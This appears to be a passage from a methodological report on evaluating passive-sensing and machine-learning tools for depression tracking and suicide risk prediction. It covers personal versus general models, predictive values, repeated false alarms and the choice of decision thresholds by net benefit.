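In one of the studies, 78 participants rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Of these, 43 had generalised anxiety disorder, major depression or both, and 35 were healthy. Depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71 across people, but only 0.40 within each person over time, with individual values from −0.11 to 0.89. So for some participants, how much they worried was almost unrelated to how low they felt.

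The spread of correlations among individuals is better evidence than its comparison with the spread among groups, which Fisher and colleagues emphasise. Correlations varied two to four times as much among individuals as among groups, but the group values were bound to be close together because each came from largely the same people at a different moment. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would give the mood and worry correlations a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 among individuals if successive ratings were independent. The actual figure was 0.22, and it barely changed when the researchers removed the carry-over from one rating to the next.

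In four of the nine comparisons, however, the average correlation within people was close to the correlation between people. The data were self-ratings and heart measurements from people who were awake or asleep in a laboratory, with no phone sensors, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller in passive sensing.

Group results automatically apply to individuals only when a process works the same way in everyone and stays stable over time, a condition called ergodicity. Adolf and Fried replied in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that this condition guarantees a valid inference, but that an inference can be valid without it. The group result may still hold for individuals once researchers account for what makes people differ or what changes over time. For example, a model might treat time at home differently for people with and without a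 job. This correction is fair and gives developers a way to address the problem, but they still have to find out which differences matter and then check that the adjusted relationship holds within people.

A tracking tool can look far better than it is if its evaluation mixes differences between people with changes within each person. In PocketPPD, differences between mothers made up about 83% of the variation in depression scores. A tool that predicted each mother's long-run average every week would therefore have a correlation of about 0.91 with the weekly scores, even though it would never detect a change. Developers can accidentally get similarly misleading results if they put some of a person's days in the training data and others in the test data, because the model may learn to recognise the person.

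*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students with iPhones for up to a year and predicted their daily ratings of mood and stress in three ways. A general model, which learned one set of patterns for everyone, generalised poorly. A hybrid model, which also received each student's identity, offered the best balance of accuracy and stability. But most of its predictive power came from the identity, so it had mainly learned how each student usually felt. Separate models for each student picked up some individual patterns but were not very reliable.

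### MONDY: a separate model for each patient

A fair test of tracking therefore compares the model with the patient's own average. Schreynemackers and colleagues did this in MONDY, the study of recurrent depression cited earlier for its 130 daily features. They gave 15 patients at a university hospital in Frankfurt a smartwatch and a phone app for up to a year. The model estimated the 20-point evening rating, which added together low mood and loss of interest, each scored from 0 to 10, using data collected the night before and during the day.

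The analysis excluded four patients with fewer than 90 valid days. For each of the other 11, the team trained a model on at least 60 days and tested it on the following period of up to 30 days, then repeated this from different starting points. The test days always came after the training days, as they would in a clinic. The baseline was the patient's average rating during the training period.

The team tried a random forest and elastic net, a linear method that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features. The table shows how many points lower each method's average error was than the baseline's.

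| Patient | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---:|---:|
| I | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| F | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| K | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| J | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| O | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| M | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| H | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| N | −0.09 | −0.33 |

Each method beat the baseline in eight of the 11 patients, though not the same eight. With so few patients, the true share of patients for whom each method beats the baseline could be anywhere from 43% to 90%. For patients H and N, both methods did worse than guessing the average.

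Most of the gains were tiny. The gain exceeded half a point on the 20-point scale for only two patients, and six of the eight successes for elastic net were below a quarter of a point. No patient's model met the accuracy threshold set in advance, which was at least 30% of the variation explained and an average error below one point. The gains may also be less statistically significant than the tests indicated, because the repeated test periods overlapped and the same days could count more than once.

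The models also had an advantage over the baseline that didn't come from the sensors, because their inputs included the day of the week, the month and the time since the study began. If a patient slowly recovers over the year, their earlier average becomes a poor prediction, and a model can beat it partly by using the date. This may matter most for patient I, whose earlier average was a particularly poor guide to later ratings. Schreynemackers and colleagues accept that elapsed time probably captured gradual trends. They did not compare the full models with a model that used only the date and time inputs, or with predictions based on the patient's ratings from the past few days. Either comparison would have made it much clearer what the sensors contributed.

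The sensor data did seem to contribute to the predictions. The team shuffled one group of features at a time, in blocks of seven days, and measured how much worse the predictions became. No type of sensor mattered most for every patient. In the elastic net models, heart rate variability mattered more for patients C and I, and app use for patient G. The regularity of movement was among the more useful signals for everyone but patient K. Gaps in the data, such as days without a heart recording, also helped to predict the ratings of four patients. These differences between patients fit the idea that depression shows up differently in different people, but with 130 features and one patient per model, some of them are probably noise.

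### Longer studies of diagnosed patients

Other long studies report much better figures. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) found nine studies, published between 2012 and 2022, that had followed people with a depression diagnosis for at least 12 weeks. Four of them reported accuracies of 81% to 91% for predicting depression or changes in mood.

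These percentages don't mean that the tools could follow a patient's illness over time. The 91% accuracy came from a study by McIntyre and colleagues that used calls, texts and location to identify people with clinically significant symptoms, so it largely measures how well the tool told people apart. The same study reported a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 93%. Accuracy is an average of those two, weighted by the numbers of cases and non-cases, so it should have been between 93% and 98%, and the three figures cannot all describe the same set of flags. Amin and colleagues also give two accuracies for another study, which separated steady from swinging moods: 84% in their text and 77% in their table.

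By their count, only one of the nine studies distinguished between worsening, relapse and recovery, using statistical associations with sleep. Only one, a study of adolescents by Mullick and colleagues, used personal models. These were more accurate than the general models, with a typical error of 2.8 points for the PHQ-9 score and 3.2 points for its change from week to week. It's hard to say how good that is without knowing how accurate it would have been to use each teenager's own average as the prediction. None of the studies checked whether its predictions stayed reliable over time.

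### When a personal model is worth the trouble

Lee, Kang and Lee conclude from their meta-analysis that monitoring should look for departures from a person's own baseline instead of applying one threshold to everyone. This is sensible, but their pooled results don't test it. The wide prediction intervals show that effects vary between studies, which could be due to the devices or the patients recruited. Better evidence for personal models comes from studies that compared them with general ones, such as those by Phanord and colleagues and Mullick and colleagues, but both of these were small.

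The first requirement for a personal model is labelled data, meaning days on which the patient also reported how they felt. MONDY needed at least 60 days of data before it could test a model, and more than a quarter of the patients didn't provide enough. Phanord and colleagues collected 8,218 data points over a year, but only 2,786 remained after cleaning, or about 116 per student. A personal model therefore requires people to answer questions for months, which passive sensing is supposed to spare them, and a clinician who already has those answers may not need the model.

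Sixty days may also be too short to learn anything useful. Amin and colleagues cite median durations of three to six months for a depressive episode. A patient could be depressed, or well, for the whole training period, and the data would then contain no example of the change the model is supposed to detect.

A personal model cannot screen a new person, because it has no labelled days from that person to learn from. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* notes that a general model can produce a result for someone who has never filled in a survey. But the general models in that study performed poorly, and their performance varied with demographic characteristics and the severity of depression. The screenshot models of Jacobucci and colleagues also failed with new people.

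A personal model can also go out of date. If the courier takes an office job, his hours at home will change whether or not he is depressed. New medication, a holiday or winter could have a similar effect. Schreynemackers and colleagues warn that the link between sensor data and symptoms probably shifts over time. Someone would have to notice that the model needs retraining and then ask the patient for more ratings.

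As a middle option between a general model and a fully personal one, a tool can compare each week with the person's own usual behaviour, as Auerbach and colleagues did with teenagers' time at home, and then apply the same rule to everyone. This takes a few weeks of sensor data to establish what is usual, but no questionnaires from the new user. It would avoid flagging the retired woman just because she is always at home. It would not help with people for whom the same change means something different, such as a student who stays in to revise for exams.

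For a screening tool, the developer should report accuracy only for people whose data were not used to develop the model. For a tool that tracks known patients, the developer should show how much more accurate it is than predicting each patient's own average or latest rating, and for how many patients it is less accurate.

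## Working out how many flags will be false

To work out how many of a tool's flags will be false, a clinic needs to know how common the condition is among the people it screens, as well as the tool's sensitivity and specificity. The same tool's flags can be right about half the time in one group and almost always wrong in another.

Suppose a health service uses a tool with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% on two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group, the tool screens for depression, which 10% of people have. The second group has just left psychiatric hospital, and the tool predicts who will die by suicide within a year. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts that risk at about 0.5%. No real tool would be equally accurate at both tasks, but keeping the accuracy the same shows the effect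 of prevalence.

| Per 10,000 people | Depression now | Suicide within a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 1,000 | 50 |
| Non-cases | 9,000 | 9,950 |
| Cases flagged (50%) | 500 | 25 |
| Non-cases flagged (5%) | 450 | 498 |
| All flags | 950 | 523 |
| PPV | 53% | 4.8% |

The tool produces about as many false positives for suicide risk as for depression, because most people in both groups are non-cases and it wrongly flags 5% of them. True positives fall from 500 for depression to 25 for suicide risk, so about half of the depression flags are correct, but only one in 21 of the suicide flags is.

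The table applies Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence arrives. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The rule is easier to use with odds:

Odds after a flag = odds before × LR+

The LR+ here is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. The odds of depression before screening are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 9 among flagged people, so the PPV is 10/19, or 53%. The odds of suicide before screening are 1 to 199, so the odds among flagged people are 10 to 199 and the PPV is 10/209, or 4.8%.

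When the outcome is rare, the PPV is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the LR+. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide each year, so a flag from this tool would raise a person's risk to about 0.1%. That is ten times the average risk, but about 999 of every 1,000 flags would still be false.

The formula can also give the accuracy a test needs to reach a chosen PPV. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculated this for an outcome with a prevalence of 1%. A PPV of 10% requires an LR+ of 11, a PPV of 25% requires 33, and a PPV of 50% requires 99. If sensitivity is 50%, an LR+ of 99 requires a specificity of about 99.5%.

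For rare outcomes, better specificity raises the PPV much more than better sensitivity does. In the suicide example, doubling the sensitivity to 100% would raise the PPV only from 4.8% to 9.1%, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would raise it to 20%.

### Suicide models built on health records

Spittal and colleagues reviewed studies of machine-learning models that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, leaving out studies that used self-reported attempts. The 53 studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The data came mostly from health records, insurance claims and national registers, and none of the models used phone or wearable sensors.

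| Outcome and type of study | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | Prevalence applied | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide, cohort | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 2.1% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 2.1% | 16% |
| Either outcome, cohort | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 1.6% | 9% |

In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the cases, and at least 83% of flags were false. Yet the AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, and many of the original papers emphasised how accurate their models were.

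The low PPV is partly due to the decision threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the 5% of people with the highest scores. If only 0.7% of people will die by suicide and the tool flags 5%, even a perfect model would have a PPV of 14%. A stricter threshold could raise the PPV, but the tool would miss even more cases.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated the PPV a model would have in six populations, using one-year rates from earlier research. The pooled LR+ values in their review were between about 6 and 10, so the last two columns describe models that perform better than the ones they found.

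| Outcome and population | One-year rate | LR+ 6 | LR+ 10 | LR+ 20 | LR+ 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 8.4% | 13% | 23% | 43% |
| Suicide after discharge for self-harm | 2.0% | 11% | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 29% | 41% | 58% | 78% |
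| Self-harm after discharge for self-harm | 16% | 53% | 66% | 79% | 91% |

The 66% for repeat self-harm may be too high, because it assumes that a model would keep an LR+ of 10 in that group. Much of a model's accuracy in the general population may come from data on past self-harm, which can't separate patients who have all just left hospital after self-harm. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) found that models performed less well among patients who had come to hospital after self-harm or a suicide attempt.

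A year is also too long for many decisions. Ward staff deciding whom to phone after discharge need to know about the next few days or weeks, when fewer people will have the outcome. The rate of self-harm after psychiatric discharge is 6.5% over one year but only 2.1% over four weeks. At an LR+ of 20, using the shorter period lowers the PPV from 58% to 30%.

*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* shows the same effect in a single set of health records. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, the PPV was 1.6% for suicide within 180 days but 0.19% within seven days. Sensitivity was similar, at 45% and 41% respectively.

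Bayes' rule applies to sensor tools in the same way, but nobody knows what LR+ to use for suicide attempts or deaths. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* (Büscher, Winkler and colleagues, 2024) found only 11 prediction studies, and only one included suicide attempts from medical records in its outcome.

### Why case-control studies make the PPV look too high

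A cohort study follows a whole group and records who becomes a case. In a case-control study, researchers start with people they already know to be cases and choose a comparison group, often of about the same size, so their choices determine the prevalence in the sample.

In one of the review's 17 case-control studies, Obeid and colleagues compared hospital patients treated for self-harm with patients who had no history of it. Of the 342 patients, 51% were cases. The model had a sensitivity of 69.5%, a specificity of 88.7% and a PPV of 86%. At the 2.1% prevalence that Spittal and colleagues took from cohort studies, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 12%.

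Sensor studies have the same problem. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies, 11 of which used one public dataset in which 23 of 55 people were depressed. Even if the pooled accuracy held elsewhere, a PPV of 90% in that dataset would fall to 59% in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed. The paper also reports a "positive likelihood ratio" of 76% at a prevalence of 20%, but that figure is the PPV, and the LR+ is about 13.

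Bayes' rule can correct for an artificial prevalence, as Spittal and colleagues had already done for the 16% in their case-control row, but not for comparison groups that are unusually easy to tell apart from the cases. One study in the review, for example, compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers.

This may be why the case-control studies of self-harm had a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 46% in the cohort studies. The case-control studies had lower specificity, so the LR+ was about the same. Corke and colleagues also found stronger predictions in controlled studies than in cohorts.

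### The case against screening and allocating treatment by score

Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. The most common definite fault was in how the studies selected patients, and most papers didn't explain their sample size or how they handled missing data. Only nine followed a recognised reporting guideline.

The review also excluded 48 studies because they hadn't published enough information to count true and false positives. When a paper reported several models, Spittal and colleagues generally used the best one, and when it reported several time windows, they used the longest, which gives the highest PPV. The pooled figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

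They conclude that the models are not accurate enough for either of the two proposed uses. The first is screening, in which a flag in the medical record prompts a fuller assessment. They judge that the models meet one of 12 standard principles for a screening programme, because researchers understand how common suicide and self-harm are. The models partly meet another, in their view, because there is some agreement about what to do after a positive result.

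The second use is deciding who gets scarce or intensive treatment. In one study of patients who had seen a mental health specialist, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A service that treated only that group would have missed the other 52%, and nearly everyone it treated would have survived those 90 days without the extra treatment.

Spittal and colleagues want everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm to get an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risks that can be changed, and effective follow-up care, none of which requires a risk score.

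They also argue that machine learning has done no better than older risk questionnaires. Corke and colleagues are a little more hopeful. Across 102 suicide models of all kinds, the pooled odds ratio was 7.7, so the odds of suicide were 7.7 times as high in the high-risk group as in the rest. The odds ratio for machine-learning models was 11.6, but its confidence interval was 6.0 to 22.3, so the difference could be due to chance. The PPV in the 36 cohort studies was 2.8%.

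### When a low PPV is still worth acting on

The weakest part of this case is its standard for a useful PPV. Spittal and colleagues say that the PPV would be high enough only with an LR+ of at least 50 and a yearly rate of at least 6.5%, or an LR+ of at least 20 and a rate of at least 16%. Both combinations give a PPV of nearly 80%. That might be reasonable for admitting someone to hospital against their will, but it seems far too strict for a friendly phone call.

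Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already raised this objection against earlier critics. Fazel helped develop one of the models they defend, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular model. A low PPV may be acceptable if a flag does no harm and the response has other benefits, such as preventing self-harm. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* also rejects the claim that a low PPV makes a model useless, because the decision should depend on how the value of each true positive compares with the drawbacks of each false one.

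To put numbers on this, Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, who estimated how accurate a model must be to justify its cost in the United States. At a specificity of 95%, the PPVs needed were very low:

| Response to a flag | Yearly cost | PPV needed for attempts | PPV needed for deaths |
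|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | $96 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The costs come from HealthDay's *Suicide risk prediction models appear cost effective in clinical practice*. For the cheaper response, one true positive in 125 flags would be enough if the aim was to prevent attempts. Spittal and colleagues calculate that the PPV for suicide in the general population runs from 0.06% to 0.10%, a range that includes the 0.07% Ross and colleagues require. The rates in US primary care may differ, but small differences in accuracy could decide whether even a cheap programme is worth its cost.

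Spittal and colleagues answer that a programme can be cost-effective and still miss most of the people it is meant to help. In the same economic study, a sensitivity of 17% was enough to justify the calls, but screening at that level would miss five of every six cases, including some people who would have benefited from a call.

A response that takes little effort may also do harm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel acknowledge that staff who see too many false positives may start to ignore flags. Calls can also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts, as some did in Knorr and Ammerman's study.

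The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fanshawe and Fazel think that knowing a patient's risk is 5% to 10% rather than 1% can help a clinician plan for safety, but they don't want treatment to be decided by a score alone. They also accept that some effective interventions don't need a risk assessment.

A score's usefulness then depends largely on whether the service can help everyone. A hospital can aim to assess every patient who comes in after self-harm, so there is little reason to let a score decide who is assessed. A primary care practice can't phone every registered patient each month, so a score that picks out people to call could be useful there even with a PPV of 1%, provided the calls help.

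A false positive from a forecasting tool is also easy to misread. If a model correctly gives 100 people a 5% risk and flags them all, about 95 will not have the outcome and will count as false positives, though they may still have been unwell and glad of some help. A false positive from a detection tool is more clearly a mistake, because the person did not have the condition when the tool flagged them.

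### Testing the same person again and again

Everything so far assumes that the tool tests each person once. Passive sensing can produce a new score every week or every day, and each score is another chance to flag someone who is not a case.

If a tool has a specificity of 95% each week and its errors are independent from one week to the next, about 7% of healthy people (0.95⁵²) would go a year without a flag. The other 93% would receive at least one. At the other extreme, a tool that made exactly the same mistakes every week would flag the same 5% of healthy people each time and never flag the rest.

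| Specificity each week | False alarms per healthy person per year | Flagged at least once if errors are independent | Flagged at least once if errors fully repeat |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 2.6 | 93% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.52 | 41% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |

The total number of false alarms is the same in both cases. For 1,000 healthy people and a specificity of 95%, the clinic would receive about 2,600 a year, either spread across 930 people or coming from the same 50 people every week.

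False positives also accumulate in cancer screening, but more slowly because the tests are less frequent. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* estimates that if people who were free of tumours at 50 took a stool test with 98% specificity every two years, about 18% would have at least one false positive by 74. A weekly phone tool would run the same number of tests in about three months.

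In practice, some false flags recur for the same people and others are new. Some people's ordinary habits look like illness, as with the retired woman in the earlier example who is always at home. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports that one participant slept until 1 p.m. two or three times a week and said they were not unwell. A tool that treats sleeping late as a warning sign would keep flagging that person. Other false flags come from one-off events, such as a holiday, a cold or exams, which can happen to anyone.

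In *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*, Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021) looked for days on which two types of data, such as movement and phone calls, were both unusual for that person. Among 27 healthy volunteers with about 90 days of data each, 11 (41%) had at least one such day, with an average of 2.5 among those 11. If the same number of unusual days had fallen at random, about 64% of the volunteers would have had at least one. If those days had all belonged to people who had one every day, the figure would have been about 1%. The data included surveys, but for ten of the 11 volunteers, both unusual types of data were always passively collected.

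False alarms can be spread very unevenly across patients. *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* reports a median specificity of 88% for a model that used only phone sensors, but an interquartile range of 14% to 96%. For at least a quarter of the patients, the model therefore flagged most of the days it should have left unflagged. In mammography, where false positives are also uneven, *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* estimates the chance of at least one over ten visits at 45% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17% for other women.

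A monitoring tool can also have high specificity and still give a clinic many false alarms. Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, reported a specificity of 99.7% for a model using both sensors and surveys. They calculated this by treating each of nearly 62,000 readings as a separate test. The model raised 188 alarms and 175 were false, so the PPV was 7%. With 132 people in the study for an average of 156 days, that is about 0.26 false alarms per person per month. At that rate, a clinic monitoring 1,000 similar people would get about 260 false alarms a month.

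These studies concern schizophrenia, and evidence on repeated false alarms in depression is scarcer. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, followed 41 people who were coming off antidepressants and asked them five times a day how restless they felt. Over four months, their method detected a rise in restlessness in 68% of those whose depressive symptoms returned and in 26% of those who stayed well. The study used self-reports rather than passive sensing, with a separate baseline for each person.

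The best-known study of monitoring for suicide risk, *One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring* (Barrigon, Romero-Medrano and colleagues, 2023), doesn't report false alarms per person. It scored the 225 Spanish outpatients mentioned earlier every day for an average of 140 days and recorded 18 suicide attempts and 14 psychiatric emergency visits. The paper suggests that a threshold with moderately high sensitivity and specificity would avoid false alarms, which is very unlikely given the study's own numbers.

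The study covered about 31,400 patient-days, of which at most 224 fell in the week before one of the 32 events. At an assumed specificity of 90%, the tool would wrongly flag about 3,100 days. Even if it also flagged all 224 days before an event, only 7% of its flags would be correct. Each patient would be wrongly flagged on about three days a month.

The developer of a monitoring tool should report the number of false alarms per person per month, the share of people who had at least one, and how many the worst-affected people had. The developer should also explain how alarms are counted, because five flagged days in a row could count as five alarms or one. Repeated testing can help detection, since a tool that misses an episode of depression in the first week may detect it in the third. Developers should therefore report sensitivity for whole episodes and how long the tool took to flag them.

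### What an unflagged result means

In the first table of this section, the tool misses 500 of the 1,000 people with depression and 25 of the 50 people who will die by suicide. Among unflagged people, 5.5% are depressed, compared with 10% of the whole group, and 0.26% will die by suicide, compared with 0.5%. Both rates are roughly half those of the whole group, so the absence of a flag is far from ruling out either depression or suicide.

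The negative predictive value hides this. In the suicide example, 99.7% of the people who are not flagged would survive the year, but so would 99.5% of the whole group. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* omits the measure because it is close to 100% at every threshold when the outcome is suicide.

Even specialists can get the negative predictive value wrong. The values Spittal and colleagues give for self-harm are below 97.9%, the share of all people who would not self-harm. That would make unflagged people more likely than average to self-harm, which is impossible for a tool with an LR+ above 1. The paper's pooled sensitivity and specificity for cohort studies give a negative predictive value of 98.8%. The risk among unflagged people is therefore 1.2%, compared with an average of 2.1%, and reporting those two risks together is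 much more informative than reporting the 98.8%.

Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment gives false reassurance and distracts services from seeing every self-harm patient promptly and following them up. If a tool doesn't flag a patient, a doctor might decide against booking another appointment they had planned, or the patient might put off asking for help despite feeling terrible. In either case, the tool would have made that patient's care worse than if there had been no screening.

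With passive sensing, a tool may also raise no flag because it had little data. Cohen and colleagues received only 57% of the passive data they expected, partly because phones ran out of battery or went into low-power mode. A monitoring tool should show "not enough data" separately from "no flag" and should not describe either as "low risk".

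## Choosing and fixing the decision threshold

Every choice of decision threshold implies a view about how many false positives are worth accepting to detect one more true case. Many developers apply a statistical rule or copy a convention without stating or discussing that view.

Suppose a hypothetical depression tool with an AUC of 0.75 is used on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in the depressed and non-depressed groups, the group means differ by d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.95 standard deviations. The formula used earlier for activity counts then gives the sensitivity at any specificity.

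| Specificity | Sensitivity | True positives | False positives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 54.5% | 54.5 | 180 |
| 90% | 37.2% | 37.2 | 90 |
| 95% | 24.5% | 24.5 | 45 |
| 99% | 8.5% | 8.5 | 9 |

### Youden's index and minimum sensitivity

A popular rule is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. At that threshold, the invented tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 68%, so it finds 68 of the 100 depressed people and wrongly flags 285 others.

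The rule gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Youden wrote that it treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when half the population has the condition. Among these 1,000 people, one percentage point of sensitivity is one person with depression, while one percentage point of specificity is nine people without it. Trading the points one for one therefore means accepting nine more false positives for each extra case detected.

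A clinic that sets its threshold by maximising Youden's J accepts up to (1 − prevalence) / prevalence false positives to avoid one missed case. For suicide in the year after psychiatric discharge, with a rate of 0.5%, that is 199. A clinic might be happy with that number, but it should know that it is accepting it. The number also changes when the tool moves to a population with a different prevalence, even though the threshold stays the same. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring more about a missed lung cancer in women than in men just because the disease is rarer in women.

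Smits still accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare condition when a flag leads only to a doctor's appointment. Early in development, a tool may not need a threshold, because the AUC is enough to show whether the signal is worth pursuing.

*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives a weighted version of the index that accounts for prevalence and the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. This solves the problem, but someone still has to specify that relative harm.

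Another common rule sets a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, and uses the highest threshold that reaches it. This treats missing more than one case in ten as unacceptable, however many false positives result. At 90% sensitivity, the invented tool would flag 656 of the 1,000 people, 566 of them wrongly. A weaker tool with an AUC of 0.65 would wrongly flag 692. A minimum sensitivity therefore does not limit the workload, and weaker tools flag more people.

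### Setting the threshold from harms

A more defensible method starts with what happens to people after a flag. Let B be the benefit of flagging someone who is a case, compared with leaving them unflagged, and let H be the harm of flagging someone who is not. For a person whose risk of being a case is r, flagging does more good than harm on average when:

r × B > (1 − r) × H

Rearranging this gives the decision threshold, p:

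Flag when r > p, where p = H / (H + B)

If a clinic would accept 19 false alarms to find one more true case, then B is 19 times H, and the threshold p is 1/20, or 5%. Accepting four false alarms gives a threshold of 20%, and accepting 99 gives 1%.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes how a doctor might set a decision threshold. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, which means they regard a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

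B depends on how well the treatment works. In another of their examples, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a side effect as harmful as a heart attack, so only people with a heart attack risk above 10% should take it. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. For a depression tool, if half the people a nurse phones never start treatment, B is roughly half what the clinic had hoped, and a threshold of 5% should rise to about 9.5%.

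H covers the nurse's time, the worry a call causes and any unwanted entry in the medical record. Both H and B depend on the action that follows a flag, so one score may need different thresholds for different actions.

This method works only if the tool is well calibrated near the threshold. The threshold and the risk must also refer to the same period, because a 5% risk over a year is very different from a 5% risk over a week.

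### Net benefit

Once a clinic has chosen p, it can compare tools and thresholds by their net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people. The last term, p/(1 − p), equals H/B, so it converts false positives into the number of true positives they cancel out. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to calculate profit when costs are in euros and sales are in dollars.

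At p = 20%, four false positives cancel one true positive. For the invented tool, this gives:

| Specificity | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000, divided by 4 | Net benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 54.5 | 45.0 | 0.0095 |
| 90% | 37.2 | 22.5 | 0.0147 |
| 95% | 24.5 | 11.3 | 0.0132 |
| 99% | 8.5 | 2.3 | 0.0062 |

A specificity of 90% is the best of the four. Its net benefit of 0.0147 is equivalent to finding 14.7 depressed people per 1,000 with no false positives. The exact optimum is at a specificity of about 91%, where a person's estimated risk is 20%. The Youden threshold has a net benefit of −0.0029, so a clinic with these values would do better to switch the tool off than to use it at that threshold.

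The best choice changes with p. The next table gives net benefit per 1,000 people and adds two strategies that need no tool.

| Strategy | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag everyone | 52.6 | 0 | −125 | −286 |
| Specificity 80% | 45.0 | 34.5 | 9.5 | −22.7 |
| Specificity 90% | 32.4 | 27.2 | 14.7 | −1.4 |
| Specificity 95% | 22.1 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Specificity 99% | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
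| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 30%, a specificity of 95% is the best option listed. At p = 5%, flagging everyone has a higher net benefit than using any of the four thresholds. The tool could still help in that case, but only with a much lower threshold. At a specificity of 38%, it would find 90 of the 100 cases and have a net benefit of 60.2. The gain over flagging everyone is equivalent to avoiding about 145 false positives per 1,000 people without missing any cases.

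### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, p. It has one line for the model, one for flagging everyone and a flat line at zero for flagging no one. At each p, the model flags people whose estimated risk is above p. The line for flagging everyone starts at the prevalence when p is zero and crosses zero when p equals the prevalence. A model is worth using if its line is the highest at every value of p that patients and clinicians could reasonably choose.

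Those values have to come before the model's results. Vickers and colleagues warn against finding where on the graph the model does best and then telling clinicians to use a threshold in that range. In their prostate example, they plotted threshold probabilities only up to 20%, because they thought nobody should require a higher risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

A low p gives false positives little weight, so net benefit is highest at low thresholds for almost any model, and for flagging everyone too. The useful measure is therefore the gap between the lines, not the height of any one of them. Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz (2025), in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning*, tested a model that used speech and transcripts from recorded interviews. They note that its net benefit was highest at low thresholds and suggest that it may be especially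 valuable for finding patients early, but the height of the line alone does not support this. The test set had 47 people, so one more true positive would raise net benefit by 0.021, which is more than the invented tool's entire net benefit at p = 20%.

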